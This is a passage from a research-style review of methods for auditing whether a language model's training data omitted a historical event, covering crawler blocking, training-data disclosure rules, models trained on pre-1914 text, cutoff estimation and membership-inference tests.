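The rise continued into 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined the million most-visited websites, about half of them mainly in English, and 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. The table gives the share that blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data.

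| Websites | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Top million | 10.6% |
| Top thousand | 25.2% |
| All rated news outlets | 34.2% |
| Outlets with high factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Outlets with low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral outlets | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 4.1% |

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found a similar gap in a different set of websites. In May 2025, 60.0% of 3,369 reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of 710 misinformation sites.

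Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of tokens from highly factual outlets in FineWeb, a cleaned English subset of Common Crawl, fell over the same period, from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 one. Blocking is a plausible cause, but the comparison does not prove it. The comparison also does not show how coverage of any particular event changed, and a highly rated outlet could still have repeated the colonial authorities' figures for Thiaroye.

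Blocking mainly affects recent writing, because developers can still use older crawls. Over 20% of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, came from pages that their sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. A corpus could therefore keep the older accounts of Thiaroye but lack reporting on France's acknowledgment in November 2024. Licensing deals can also make corpora differ. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others, so two developers could have different coverage of a debate in France.

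A block does not prove that the text is missing from the training data. Other sites may have copied it, and compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, although tests that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied. The publisher also may not have chosen to block crawlers. *Who sets the consent signal?* cites an estimate that publishing software or search-optimization tools generate at least 10% of robots.txt files. A small Senegalese news site might block AI crawlers only because its software does so by default.

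### Chinese rules on training data

In China, the state tells developers what to leave out. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require lawful sources of training data and forbid generating content that incites subversion of state power. Later technical standards specify how developers should select and check their data.

The draft national standard in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* requires providers to assess each source before collecting from it, and bars them from using the source if more than 5% of its data is "illegal and unhealthy". For contested history, this could remove much more than the offending text. If 6% of a newspaper archive broke the rules, a provider would also have to exclude the other 94%, including reports on events that no censor objects to.

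A separate standard covers data for pretraining and fine-tuning. A March 2024 draft defined safety to include censoring content that criticizes Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light, according to CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. China's standards committee adopted the final version in April 2025. It requires developers to label every data sample with information such as its source, web address and dataset name, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. It took effect on November 1, 2025, according to another Digital Policy Alert entry.

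With such provenance labels, an auditor could compare a provider's sources with an outside list and see which newspapers or archives were absent. But the labels are for providers and the bodies that assess them, and outsiders normally see only the finished model and its refusals. The labels also cover only the data a provider kept, so a missing newspaper could be one the provider rejected or one it never considered.

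### Public summaries in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), they must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, measured by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000 domains. Developers do not have to give the exact mixture of sources or identify individual works. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before the duty began.

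Early compliance was poor. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for public summaries of training content for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. The best was for Apertus, a Swiss family of open models. The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, mentioned Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. This helps an auditor looking for local history, although it does not show which events the pages covered.

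Many more summaries are now available. By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers in Dublin, listed 80, as well as 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none. Most of the large developers had grades around C for transparency and D+ for usefulness. In August, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. Most providers named Common Crawl but not the version, so an auditor could not look up which pages had been available to those providers.

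OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated September 2, is typical. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names one public dataset, Common Crawl. It lists categories such as technical repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals" instead of domains. It describes language coverage as strong in English and substantial in the EU's official languages and others. An auditor could not tell from the summary whether the corpus contained one page on Thiaroye or a thousand.

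The Commission has started to enforce the rules, sending its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That week it asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published a summary, how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But even full compliance would not reveal a missing event. A small Senegalese news site would probably fall outside the top 10% of domains, and a filter could have removed a listed domain's pages on Thiaroye. Open Future argues in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that complete lists would look nearly the same for all the major developers, because they all use much the same public text. If so, the lists would do little to explain why one model learned about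 an event and another didn't.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their datasets in 12 categories for systems released since January 2022, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law and lost its request for a preliminary injunction in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The law stayed in force while xAI appealed, and CAIDP expected a ruling later in 2026 (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*). Even if the law survives, a high-level summary is too general to show whether one event is missing. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares such disclosures to nutrition labels, which give the amount of sugar in a food but do not name the farm that grew it.

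### What records add to a model's answer

An auditor who can search both the raw crawl and the final corpus can tell whether missing pages were removed or never collected, which questioning the model would not reveal. If pages about Thiaroye are in the crawl but not the corpus, the developer's pipeline removed them, and running its filters one at a time can show which one did. If the pages are missing from the crawl too, restoring filtered text won't help.

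Open corpora can also help with closed models. In another invented example, an auditor finds 50 events that each have about five pages in Common Crawl, as the event in question does, and 35 of them have no pages left in an open corpus. This suggests that the prior probability of omission is 70%, not the 20% assumed earlier for an obscure event. The model's silence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, then raises the probability only to about 74%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the records. The estimate depends on the assumption that the closed model's developer filters similarly and has no other source for the event. OpenAI, for example, also trained GPT-6 Astra on data from private partners and on text generated by its earlier models.

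Even when the pages are in the corpus, the auditor still has to question the model to find out whether it learned from them.

Records are also of little use for history that never went online, such as any archival sheets on Thiaroye that nobody has scanned. Searches of the crawl and the corpus would both find nothing, even though no filter had removed anything. An auditor can discover such a gap only if the outside list draws on archives and interviews as well as the web. Even then, the list will miss any event that left no record anywhere.

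## Experiments on models trained with a known gap

Auditors who infer that a closed model's corpus omitted an event can seldom check whether they are right. Models trained only on old text offer a way to check such inferences. If every document in a corpus dates from before 1914, the corpus contains nothing about the First World War, and an auditor who concludes otherwise from the model's answers has either made a mistake or found a misdated document. Such a gap also covers thousands of events, enough to measure how often the model gives each kind of answer.

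Instructing a modern model to ignore everything after 1913 would be easier than training a model only on earlier text, but *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that such instructions fail because models cannot reliably judge which parts of their knowledge come from after a given date.

### A corpus that ends in 1913

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the corpus comes from books in Harvard Library's collections, and the rest includes parliamentary debates, court proceedings and scientific papers.

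Ordinary post-training would have introduced knowledge from after the cutoff, because present-day people or models write the sample replies. Luo and colleagues instead built each reply from a passage in a pre-1913 document. A program rejected any reply that used a word missing from its passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) states the same requirement mathematically for another set of models with fixed cutoffs. The leakage term in its equation is zero if neither the pretraining text nor the sample conversations postdate the cutoff.

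To test the gap, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries and called the set HISTORY-EVENT. They measured the probability each model assigned to a description of each event and checked whether the model could generate any correct statement about it.

### How improbable an event looks to a model

The measure of improbability is surprisal, in bits per byte:

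bits per byte = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

NLL is the negative log-likelihood. The model assigns each token in a description a probability given the tokens before it, and the NLL is minus the sum of the natural logarithms of those probabilities. Dividing the NLL by ln 2 converts it to bits, and dividing that by the text's length in bytes (about one per letter in English) makes it possible to compare models that split text into different tokens.

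Suppose a model gives an 80-byte sentence a probability of 1 in 2^96. Its surprisal is 96/80, or 1.2 bits per byte. At 1.6 bits per byte, the same sentence would be about four billion times less probable. The averages for events before and after each model's cutoff differ by roughly this much:

| Model | Cutoff | Surprisal before cutoff | Surprisal after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
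| TypewriterLM, Self-Instruct | 1913 | 1.23 | 1.62 |
| TypewriterLM, LIMA | 1913 | 1.96 | 2.54 |
| talkie-1930, base | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 |
| talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 1930 | 1.32 | 1.87 |
| GPT-1900, base | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 |
| GPT-1900, instruction-tuned | 1900 | 1.54 | 2.19 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (modern) | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 |

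A "base" model has had only pretraining. Self-Instruct and LIMA are two versions of TypewriterLM, post-trained on 287,860 and 1,030 examples respectively. The modern model's second figure is based on only 38 events. The model's surprisal stays roughly flat across the centuries its corpus covers.

Every historical model assigned lower probability to later events, so on average surprisal detects the gap. But no fixed threshold would work across models. The LIMA version of TypewriterLM has higher surprisal for events its corpus could have covered (1.96) than the base version has for events its corpus could not have covered (1.60). Both versions had the same pretraining, so a small amount of post-training raised surprisal about twice as much as the gap did. An auditor therefore has to compare events within one model.

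Even then, a rise does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the event itself. The scored text ends with a phrase like "This took place in 1964", and a year that rarely appears in a pre-1913 corpus gets a low probability whatever the event. New vocabulary has a similar effect. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained models of up to 349 million parameters on about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, then compared words from that period with later words in matched sentences. In the largest model, the later words took about 3.1 more bits per byte to encode. Two modern Polish models did not show this gap.

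The surprisal of TypewriterLM's base version rose by less than 0.4 on whole descriptions. The two tests differ in language and design, but this result would be expected if a few unfamiliar words account for much of the rise. A description of Thiaroye would contain hardly any unfamiliar words, because it would mention soldiers, a camp and a dispute over pay, all of which a model can learn about from text on other events.

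Surprisal can also rise most steeply long after a model's training cutoff. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They then calculated its surprisal for nearly 5,000 short descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Surprisal increased after 1930, most sharply in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The increase may have been smaller in the 1930s because many of the decade's politicians, technologies and disputes already appeared in earlier text. An auditor who took the steepest part of the curve for the cutoff would place it at least 20 years too late.

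### Asking the model what happened

For the recall test, Luo and colleagues described each event and asked the model to explain it and give the year. They excluded descriptions that contained a year, which left 2,148. They then kept the 1,744 events for which a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave the right year and showed knowledge of the event. Gemini also graded the historical models' answers. The strict standard required the correct year and some correct information beyond the description, while the relaxed standard dropped the year requirement.

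An answer that fails the relaxed standard contains no correct detail beyond what the question supplied, so it is "silent" as defined in the earlier calculation. The last column below uses the relaxed figures to estimate how much more often a model is silent about events after its cutoff than about events before it.

| Model | Strict, before | Strict, after | Relaxed, before | Relaxed, after | Likelihood ratio of silence |
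|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 34.5% | 0.0% | 53.3% | 0.9% | 2.1 |
| talkie-1930, base | 2.9% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.3% | 1.1 |
| TypewriterLM, Self-Instruct | 6.2% | 0.1% | 20.3% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| TypewriterLM, LIMA | 3.6% | 0.0% | 20.5% | 0.3% | 1.3 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 0.0% | 6.1% | 0.4% | 1.1 |
| GPT-1900, instruction-tuned | 5.6% | 0.0% | 13.5% | 0.2% | 1.2 |
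| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.0 |

Silence is weak evidence of omission in every row. The Self-Instruct version of TypewriterLM is silent about 80% of the events before its cutoff, even though they are prominent enough to appear in Wikipedia's century timelines. That is the same rate as in the invented example of an obscure event. With talkie-1930, the best of the eight, an auditor who put the chance that the corpus omitted an event at 20% would raise it to about 35% after observing silence.

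A correct detail is far more informative. The instruction-tuned talkie-1930 gave one for 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of events after it, a ratio of about 59. One correct detail would therefore lower the same estimate of absence from 20% to about 0.4%. The real ratio is probably higher, because some correct answers about later events came from later documents included in the corpus by mistake.

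The two talkie-1930 rows also show that the base model's silence depended little on its corpus. Instruction tuning raised relaxed recall from 8.8% to 53.3%. Some of the gain may be new knowledge, since the tuning material included old encyclopedias, but much of it probably came from practice in answering questions, which a base model trained to continue text has not had. The base model's silence about an event from 1850 was therefore often a failure of recall rather than a gap in its corpus.

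These ratios assume that the corpora covered the events before the cutoff, which nobody checked event by event. Luo and colleagues say their corpus leans heavily toward American and British publications and does not represent other English-speaking regions. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, relays a similar warning from another researcher, Ahmad, that the unequal survival and digitization of archives shape all such models. If some of the earlier events were also missing from the corpora, silence is somewhat more informative than the table suggests.

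A model can also learn very little from a page in its corpus if the page was poorly transcribed. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on the output of conventional text recognition from scanned books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

For a fairer comparison, the same team trained a "modern twin" on web text. The twin has the same architecture as talkie-1930 and used the same amount of computation, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the models' download page. It did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved its lead. The cutoff therefore explains only about half of talkie-1930's shortfall.

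Today's large models recall far more. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed the selection test on 81% of the 2,148 events. If its corpus covered all of them, its failure to recall an event this famous would have a likelihood ratio of at least 5, enough to raise the probability that the event was missing from the corpus from 20% to about 57%. This estimate can't be extended to events too obscure for a century timeline, which include many from contested local histories.

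### Knowledge from after the cutoff

Some leaks were obvious from a single answer. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's corpus with a classifier trained to detect anachronistic phrases in each document. But when they asked an earlier 7-billion-parameter version who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. It dated two of the laws two years late, to 1935, but no document from 1930 could have supplied the answer. The 13-billion-parameter version had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

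A leaked fact also gives the auditor something to search for, while a model's silence about an event from 1850 offers no comparable lead. An early version of TypewriterLM had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and a later one gave 1918 as the year of Czechoslovakia's founding. Luo and colleagues searched the corpus and found likely sources in the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789, and a series on American mineral resources, which began in 1882. The library records dated volumes by the year their series started, so the date filter let through some published decades later. Luo and colleagues have not traced a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

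Ranke-4B is a family of models with four billion parameters and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. In an online exchange (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025), DGoettlich explains that the team drops documents of doubtful date, uses the latest date when several are possible, and checks during training that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not from after it.

Kocur's audit shows why even careful dating leaves some uncertainty about the gap. Thirteen scans of modern editions had entered the Polish collection, and the archive's date field did not identify any of them. A separate source of literary texts contributed 90 documents that were certainly later than 1918, including Proust translations from the late 1930s. These documents remained in the training corpus and made up 0.04% of its bytes. Kocur put the upper limit on later text from that source at 0.38%.

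Text from before the cutoff can also contain dates and names that seem to come from after it. One encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because text recognition had misread 1289, and a document about a loan from 1908 gave 1968 as the year of final repayment. "Stalin" appeared in the press of 1914 as another person's surname. A correct answer from a historical model is strong evidence of a leak only if the model could not have guessed it or learned it from such material.

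### Estimating when the training data ends

Researchers have also used the outputs of ordinary models to work out when their training data ends. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on these versions, which is another way of expressing how improbable a text is under a model. They called the month with the lowest perplexity the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia. The method requires the model's word probabilities but not its training corpus.

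For models trained on the Pile, an open corpus that includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, the method identified that month. It also worked on *New York Times* articles, where perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when the Pile's web data ended. Models trained on RedPajama had the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from mid-2019, even though RedPajama included a copy from March 2023. The team searched RedPajama and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, mostly from web crawls. Deduplication had missed them because of small differences between copies, such as citation numbers.

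The same study also found that FalconRW fitted Wikipedia text even though its developers had excluded every page from wikipedia.org. The model fitted versions from around January 2020 best. Other websites had copied the articles, so an auditor who saw wikipedia.org on a list of excluded domains would have been wrong to infer that the text was missing from the training data.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's training cutoff from its answers alone. The language model DeepSeek-V3 drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713, including one that asks for the date of an actor's death. DeepSeek-V3 also scored each tested model's answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average score dropped. The researchers tracked refusals separately because a developer may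 train a model to decline questions about events after a stated date even if the pretraining corpus covered them.

Grok 4's scores dropped abruptly. They averaged about 1.7 until late 2024, close to the November 2024 cutoff its developer declared, and its refusal rate then rose from 6.5% to 77.0%. The model gave November 2023 when asked for its cutoff. For GPT-OSS-120B, the test found a cutoff of September 2023, although OpenAI's stated date was in mid-2024. One possible reason for the earlier date is that people keep writing about an event for months or years afterward, so a corpus contains relatively little about its final months.

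Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the developer may have added only selected material from the period between the two drops. But the model refused 46.8% of questions about that period, compared with 28.7% of questions about earlier events, so training to be more cautious about recent events could explain at least part of the first drop.

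Despite these ambiguities, such estimates are useful when developers disclose little. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's actual cutoff can be a few months later than the stated one. *HindsightBench* (2026), a black-box audit, estimates cutoffs of July 2025 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and December 2024 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *Re-Search* (2026) relies on a behavioral estimate for the Qwen model because its developer reports no cutoff. For the DeepSeek model, it cites the developer's public summary of training content, which gives about May 2025 as the latest collection date for some of the data.

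All these methods depend on pooling results from many texts or questions. Cheng and colleagues found that their curves became unreliable with only 50 pages per month, and Pęzik and colleagues asked about seven questions for every week of news. GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 0.72 out of 2 on events before its detected cutoff, so a wrong answer to any one question would have revealed almost nothing. The cutoff was visible because hundreds of answers got worse at about the same date. An auditor asking about Thiaroye has far fewer answers to pool, because it is a single event and there are perhaps a dozen ways to ask about it.

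### Comparing a censored encyclopedia with an uncensored one

Censorship removes selected subjects rather than everything after a cutoff date. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) studied censored text before chatbots were common. Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia whose staff review every edit before publication, had 16 million entries in 2019, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. It had no page on the "June 4th Incident", the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen protests. When the researchers tried to create one, the site returned an error.

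Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. An earlier team had trained one set of embeddings on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm. For words in ten political categories, Yang and Roberts measured whether the embeddings were closer to those of positive or negative words. They used two lists of positive and negative words, one drawn from Communist Party propaganda themes (such as stability against chaos) and one of general praise and criticism.

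Words for democracy were more negative in the Baidu Baike embeddings by about half a standard deviation on both lists, and words for the Party were more positive by 1.05 and 1.39 standard deviations. Words for historical events differed much less, by 0.14 and 0.27, and only the second difference was statistically significant.

The clearest failure concerned activists and dissidents whom the Party denounces. Yang and Roberts expected Baidu Baike to associate them with negative words more than Chinese Wikipedia did. It did so on the propaganda list, but the difference was reversed on the general list. They suggest that Baidu Baike had too little text about these people to form strong associations. Although it was much larger than Chinese Wikipedia, it had fewer pages linking to 12 of the 18 figures.

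The comparison excluded complete omissions because a word had to be in both vocabularies to be compared. The researchers dropped six target words that one of the encyclopedias lacked. The method measures how a corpus treats a subject it covers, and becomes less reliable as the coverage shrinks.

The difference did not show up in ordinary accuracy scores either. Yang and Roberts used each set of embeddings to train programs that labeled news headlines as positive or negative. The best pair was 82.8% accurate with Baidu Baike and 81.6% accurate with Wikipedia. But the Baidu Baike versions tended to rate headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively, and headlines about leaders the Party praises more positively. For headlines about historical events, they found no consistent difference.

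Censorship may not explain every difference, since the encyclopedias also have different editors, readers and sizes. An experiment that further trains one model on Chinese state media avoids this problem, but it adds text to the corpus instead of leaving text out.

### From a missing era to a missing event

An experiment in Persian more closely resembles the problem of a single missing event. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining a small English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They prepared versions of the Persian text that lacked information on 500 chosen facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. They kept the rest of the text, so related material still surrounded each gap.

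One version lacked every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Einstein and Princeton. This removed only 0.6% of the text. Another lacked every sentence that mentioned Einstein. A third replaced the original sentences with neutral ones containing his name, to test whether familiarity with the name mattered. As a control, the team removed a comparable amount of text at random but kept every mention of the chosen subjects and objects. This separates the effect of losing the facts from the effect of having less text.

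Removing only the sentences that linked the two parts of a fact left other evidence for it. Similarly, a filter that removes every page about the shooting at Thiaroye could leave many traces of it elsewhere. A page on colonial soldiers' pensions may mention the deaths in passing, and an article on French-Senegalese relations may refer to an apology. A date cutoff leaves fewer such traces because it also removes everything people wrote later about an event's consequences.

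Context can also help a model guess. Oji and colleagues tested whether a model knew each fact by comparing the probability it gave the true sentence with those it gave four false ones. If the false answers were random, a model could use a Persian name to pick an Iranian city without knowing where the person was born. Scores were much lower when all five cities were plausible. A model could likewise guess the answer to a question about Thiaroye if the wording hints at it.

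The Persian results also show that a model can fail a question in one language even though its corpus stated the answer in another. When the researchers removed every Persian sentence about a subject, the model failed to carry over most of the facts it had learned in English. Facts about Persian subjects, which are rare in the English corpus, hardly transferred. The model had only 572 million parameters, and larger ones may do better.

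A gap created by a time cutoff is therefore easier to detect than a selective gap. The later events in HISTORY-EVENT brought new words, dates and states, which raised surprisal and made correct guesses rare. Suppose that related text lets a model guess a correct detail about a missing event 10% of the time, instead of the 0.9% that talkie-1930 managed for events after its cutoff. If its recall of covered events stayed at 53.3%, the likelihood ratio favoring presence after a correct detail would fall from about 59 to about 5. The ratio favoring absence after silence would fall from 2.1 to 1.9. Asking for unpredictable details, such as a victim's name, would keep correct guesses rare, but a model is also less likely to recall such details when its corpus did cover them.

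The historical models also were not trained to avoid particular events, so their makers could mostly rule out suppression. An auditor of a commercial model has to consider suppression, which further weakens the evidence from silence. The asymmetry between silence and a correct answer should remain, though in weaker form, because refusal training makes silence more common but doesn't make unguessable details easier to produce.

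Pooling results across events could recover some of the lost power if one cause removed many events. Developers who filter hazardous knowledge from a corpus remove a whole subject at once, and a censor's keyword list may do the same to a state's massacres. Suppose an auditor asks about ten such events and the model is silent on all of them. If the corpus covered all ten, and the model recalled each independently at talkie-1930's rate, the chance of ten silences would be about 1 in 2,000. At the rate of TypewriterLM's Self-Instruct version, it would be about 1 in 10. To check whether the events were simply too obscure, the auditor also needs to ask about ten uncontested events with similar amounts of published coverage. But training the model to avoid the whole subject would produce the same ten silences, and asking about more events from the same category would not show whether the cause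 was that training or a gap in the corpus.

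## Tests of whether particular texts were in the training data

An auditor can start from a document instead of an event. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a model's training data included a particular text, such as an old newspaper article about Thiaroye. If such tests could show that the training data included no surviving account of the 1944 shooting there, the auditor would have found an omission without asking the model about the shooting.

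### How a membership test works

To test whether an article was in a model's training corpus, an auditor first gives it a score that should be higher if the model trained on it. The auditor then scores comparison texts that are certainly outside the corpus and uses their scores to set a threshold. If 10 of 1,000 comparison texts exceed the threshold, the test will wrongly flag about 1% of similar texts outside the corpus. Researchers call texts in the corpus "members" and all other texts "non-members".

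Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe several scores in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*. The simplest uses the model's loss, which is the same negative log-likelihood used to calculate surprisal, divided by the number of tokens. Training lowers the loss on texts in the corpus, so a low loss suggests that a text was included. But Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* that a model may also predict an unseen text well because it has learned similar phrases elsewhere. The score could therefore wrongly suggest that the corpus contained an army communiqué full of stock phrases, or that it lacked a survivor's unusual letter.

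A reference-model score corrects for this by comparing the loss with that of a second model, which did not train on the text. Suppose the communiqué has a loss of 2.0 under both models, while the letter has a loss of 3.0 under the audited model and 3.4 under the reference model. The comparison suggests that the audited model trained on the letter, even though the communiqué has the lower loss, because only the letter's loss is lower than it is under the reference model. It is difficult to find a reference model that certainly did not train on either text.

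Another score, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens in a text, for example the lowest 20%. In an account of Thiaroye, these might include victims' names and regiment numbers. A model that never trained on the account would probably give some of these tokens very low probabilities, which training on it should have raised.

These three scores require word probabilities, which many providers do not release. Hallinan and colleagues' n-gram coverage test needs only the text the model generates. The auditor gives the model the first half of a text and asks it to reconstruct the rest, typically 50 times. For each attempt, the auditor calculates the share of the true second half that the attempt reproduces, counting only word sequences of at least a minimum length. If the second half has 200 words and an attempt reproduces one passage of 12 words and another of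 18, its coverage is 15%. The auditor then combines the coverage scores, for example by taking the highest.

A high score can reveal memorized text, such as an official phrase that state media repeat. A low score is harder to interpret, because a model trained to decline anything about Thiaroye might refuse every time it is tested on an article about it. The article would then score like a text from outside the corpus, even if it was in the training data.

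### How well the tests work on pretraining data

The usual measure of a test's accuracy is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, an earlier family of open models from the Allen Institute, to test 15 scores that need no labeled examples. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary, and where possible on date and quality. They excluded any non-member if at least 20% of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. The table gives average AUCs for models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

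| Score | Pretraining text | Midtraining text | Post-training text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Loss adjusted for how well the text compresses | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Probabilities adjusted for how common each token is | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Average of all tests | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

On pretraining text, the best test ranks a member above a non-member only 61% of the time. The higher midtraining figures come mostly from a collection of school math problems. The more effective tests averaged 0.88 on these problems and about 0.61 on forum posts from the same stage. On academic papers from pretraining, they averaged 0.50, no better than guessing. The benchmark had no category for historical writing, but an article about Thiaroye is more like an academic paper than a math problem.

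The tests worked slightly better on larger models, but improved little beyond 13 billion parameters. Three methods that learned from texts labeled as in or out of the training data did no better overall, and their accuracy fell or stayed near chance when they were tested on an unfamiliar kind of text. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports even weaker results for Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. It compared text from before and after a particular point in training, and none of its tests had an AUC significantly above chance on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

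Neither result rules out a better test, because the weakness could lie in the scores. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much evidence a document leaves behind. They repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B with the same data in the same order, except for 7,814 inserted documents. They chose each inserted document by coin flip from a pair of similar ones. The original model, which had trained on neither document in any pair, served as a nearly perfect reference.

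For 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, inserting one document in the training data once raised the average log-probability of its tokens by 0.0221 relative to its partner, making each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so training clearly left a trace. But the gains varied so much between documents that a test with a 1% false-positive rate detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%.

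Real auditors do not have such a good reference model. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.603 when the reference was the checkpoint from just before midtraining. The best AUC without any reference was 0.566.

Results also depended on the kind of text. Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source. With the near-perfect reference, they detected 52% of posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. An auditor would therefore need comparison texts from the same source as the document, as well as a good reference model.

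### Why earlier results looked better

Earlier tests often seemed to work because the texts in the training data (members) and the texts outside it (non-members) also differed in other ways. The popular WikiMIA benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. A test could separate the two groups by recognizing recent subjects and vocabulary, even if the model retained no trace of individual articles. Das and colleagues, cited by Banaei and colleagues, showed that simple classifiers could outperform published membership tests on several such benchmarks without using the language model.

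A rough comparison shows that a text's date can affect a model's surprisal far more than whether the text was in the training data. If a token averages four bytes, the gain of 0.0221 that Banaei and colleagues measured is about 0.008 bits per byte. The surprisal of TypewriterLM, the model with a 1913 cutoff, was 0.36 bits per byte higher for events after the cutoff than for events before it, a difference about 45 times as large.

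Hallinan and colleagues tried to control for subject by comparing old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles. N-gram coverage had an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.83 for GPT-4o on a benchmark that used different articles from before 2017 and after March 2024, but 0.57 and 0.55 on the paired versions. Part of the drop may be because paired versions share text, so a model that memorized the old one could reproduce parts of the new one.

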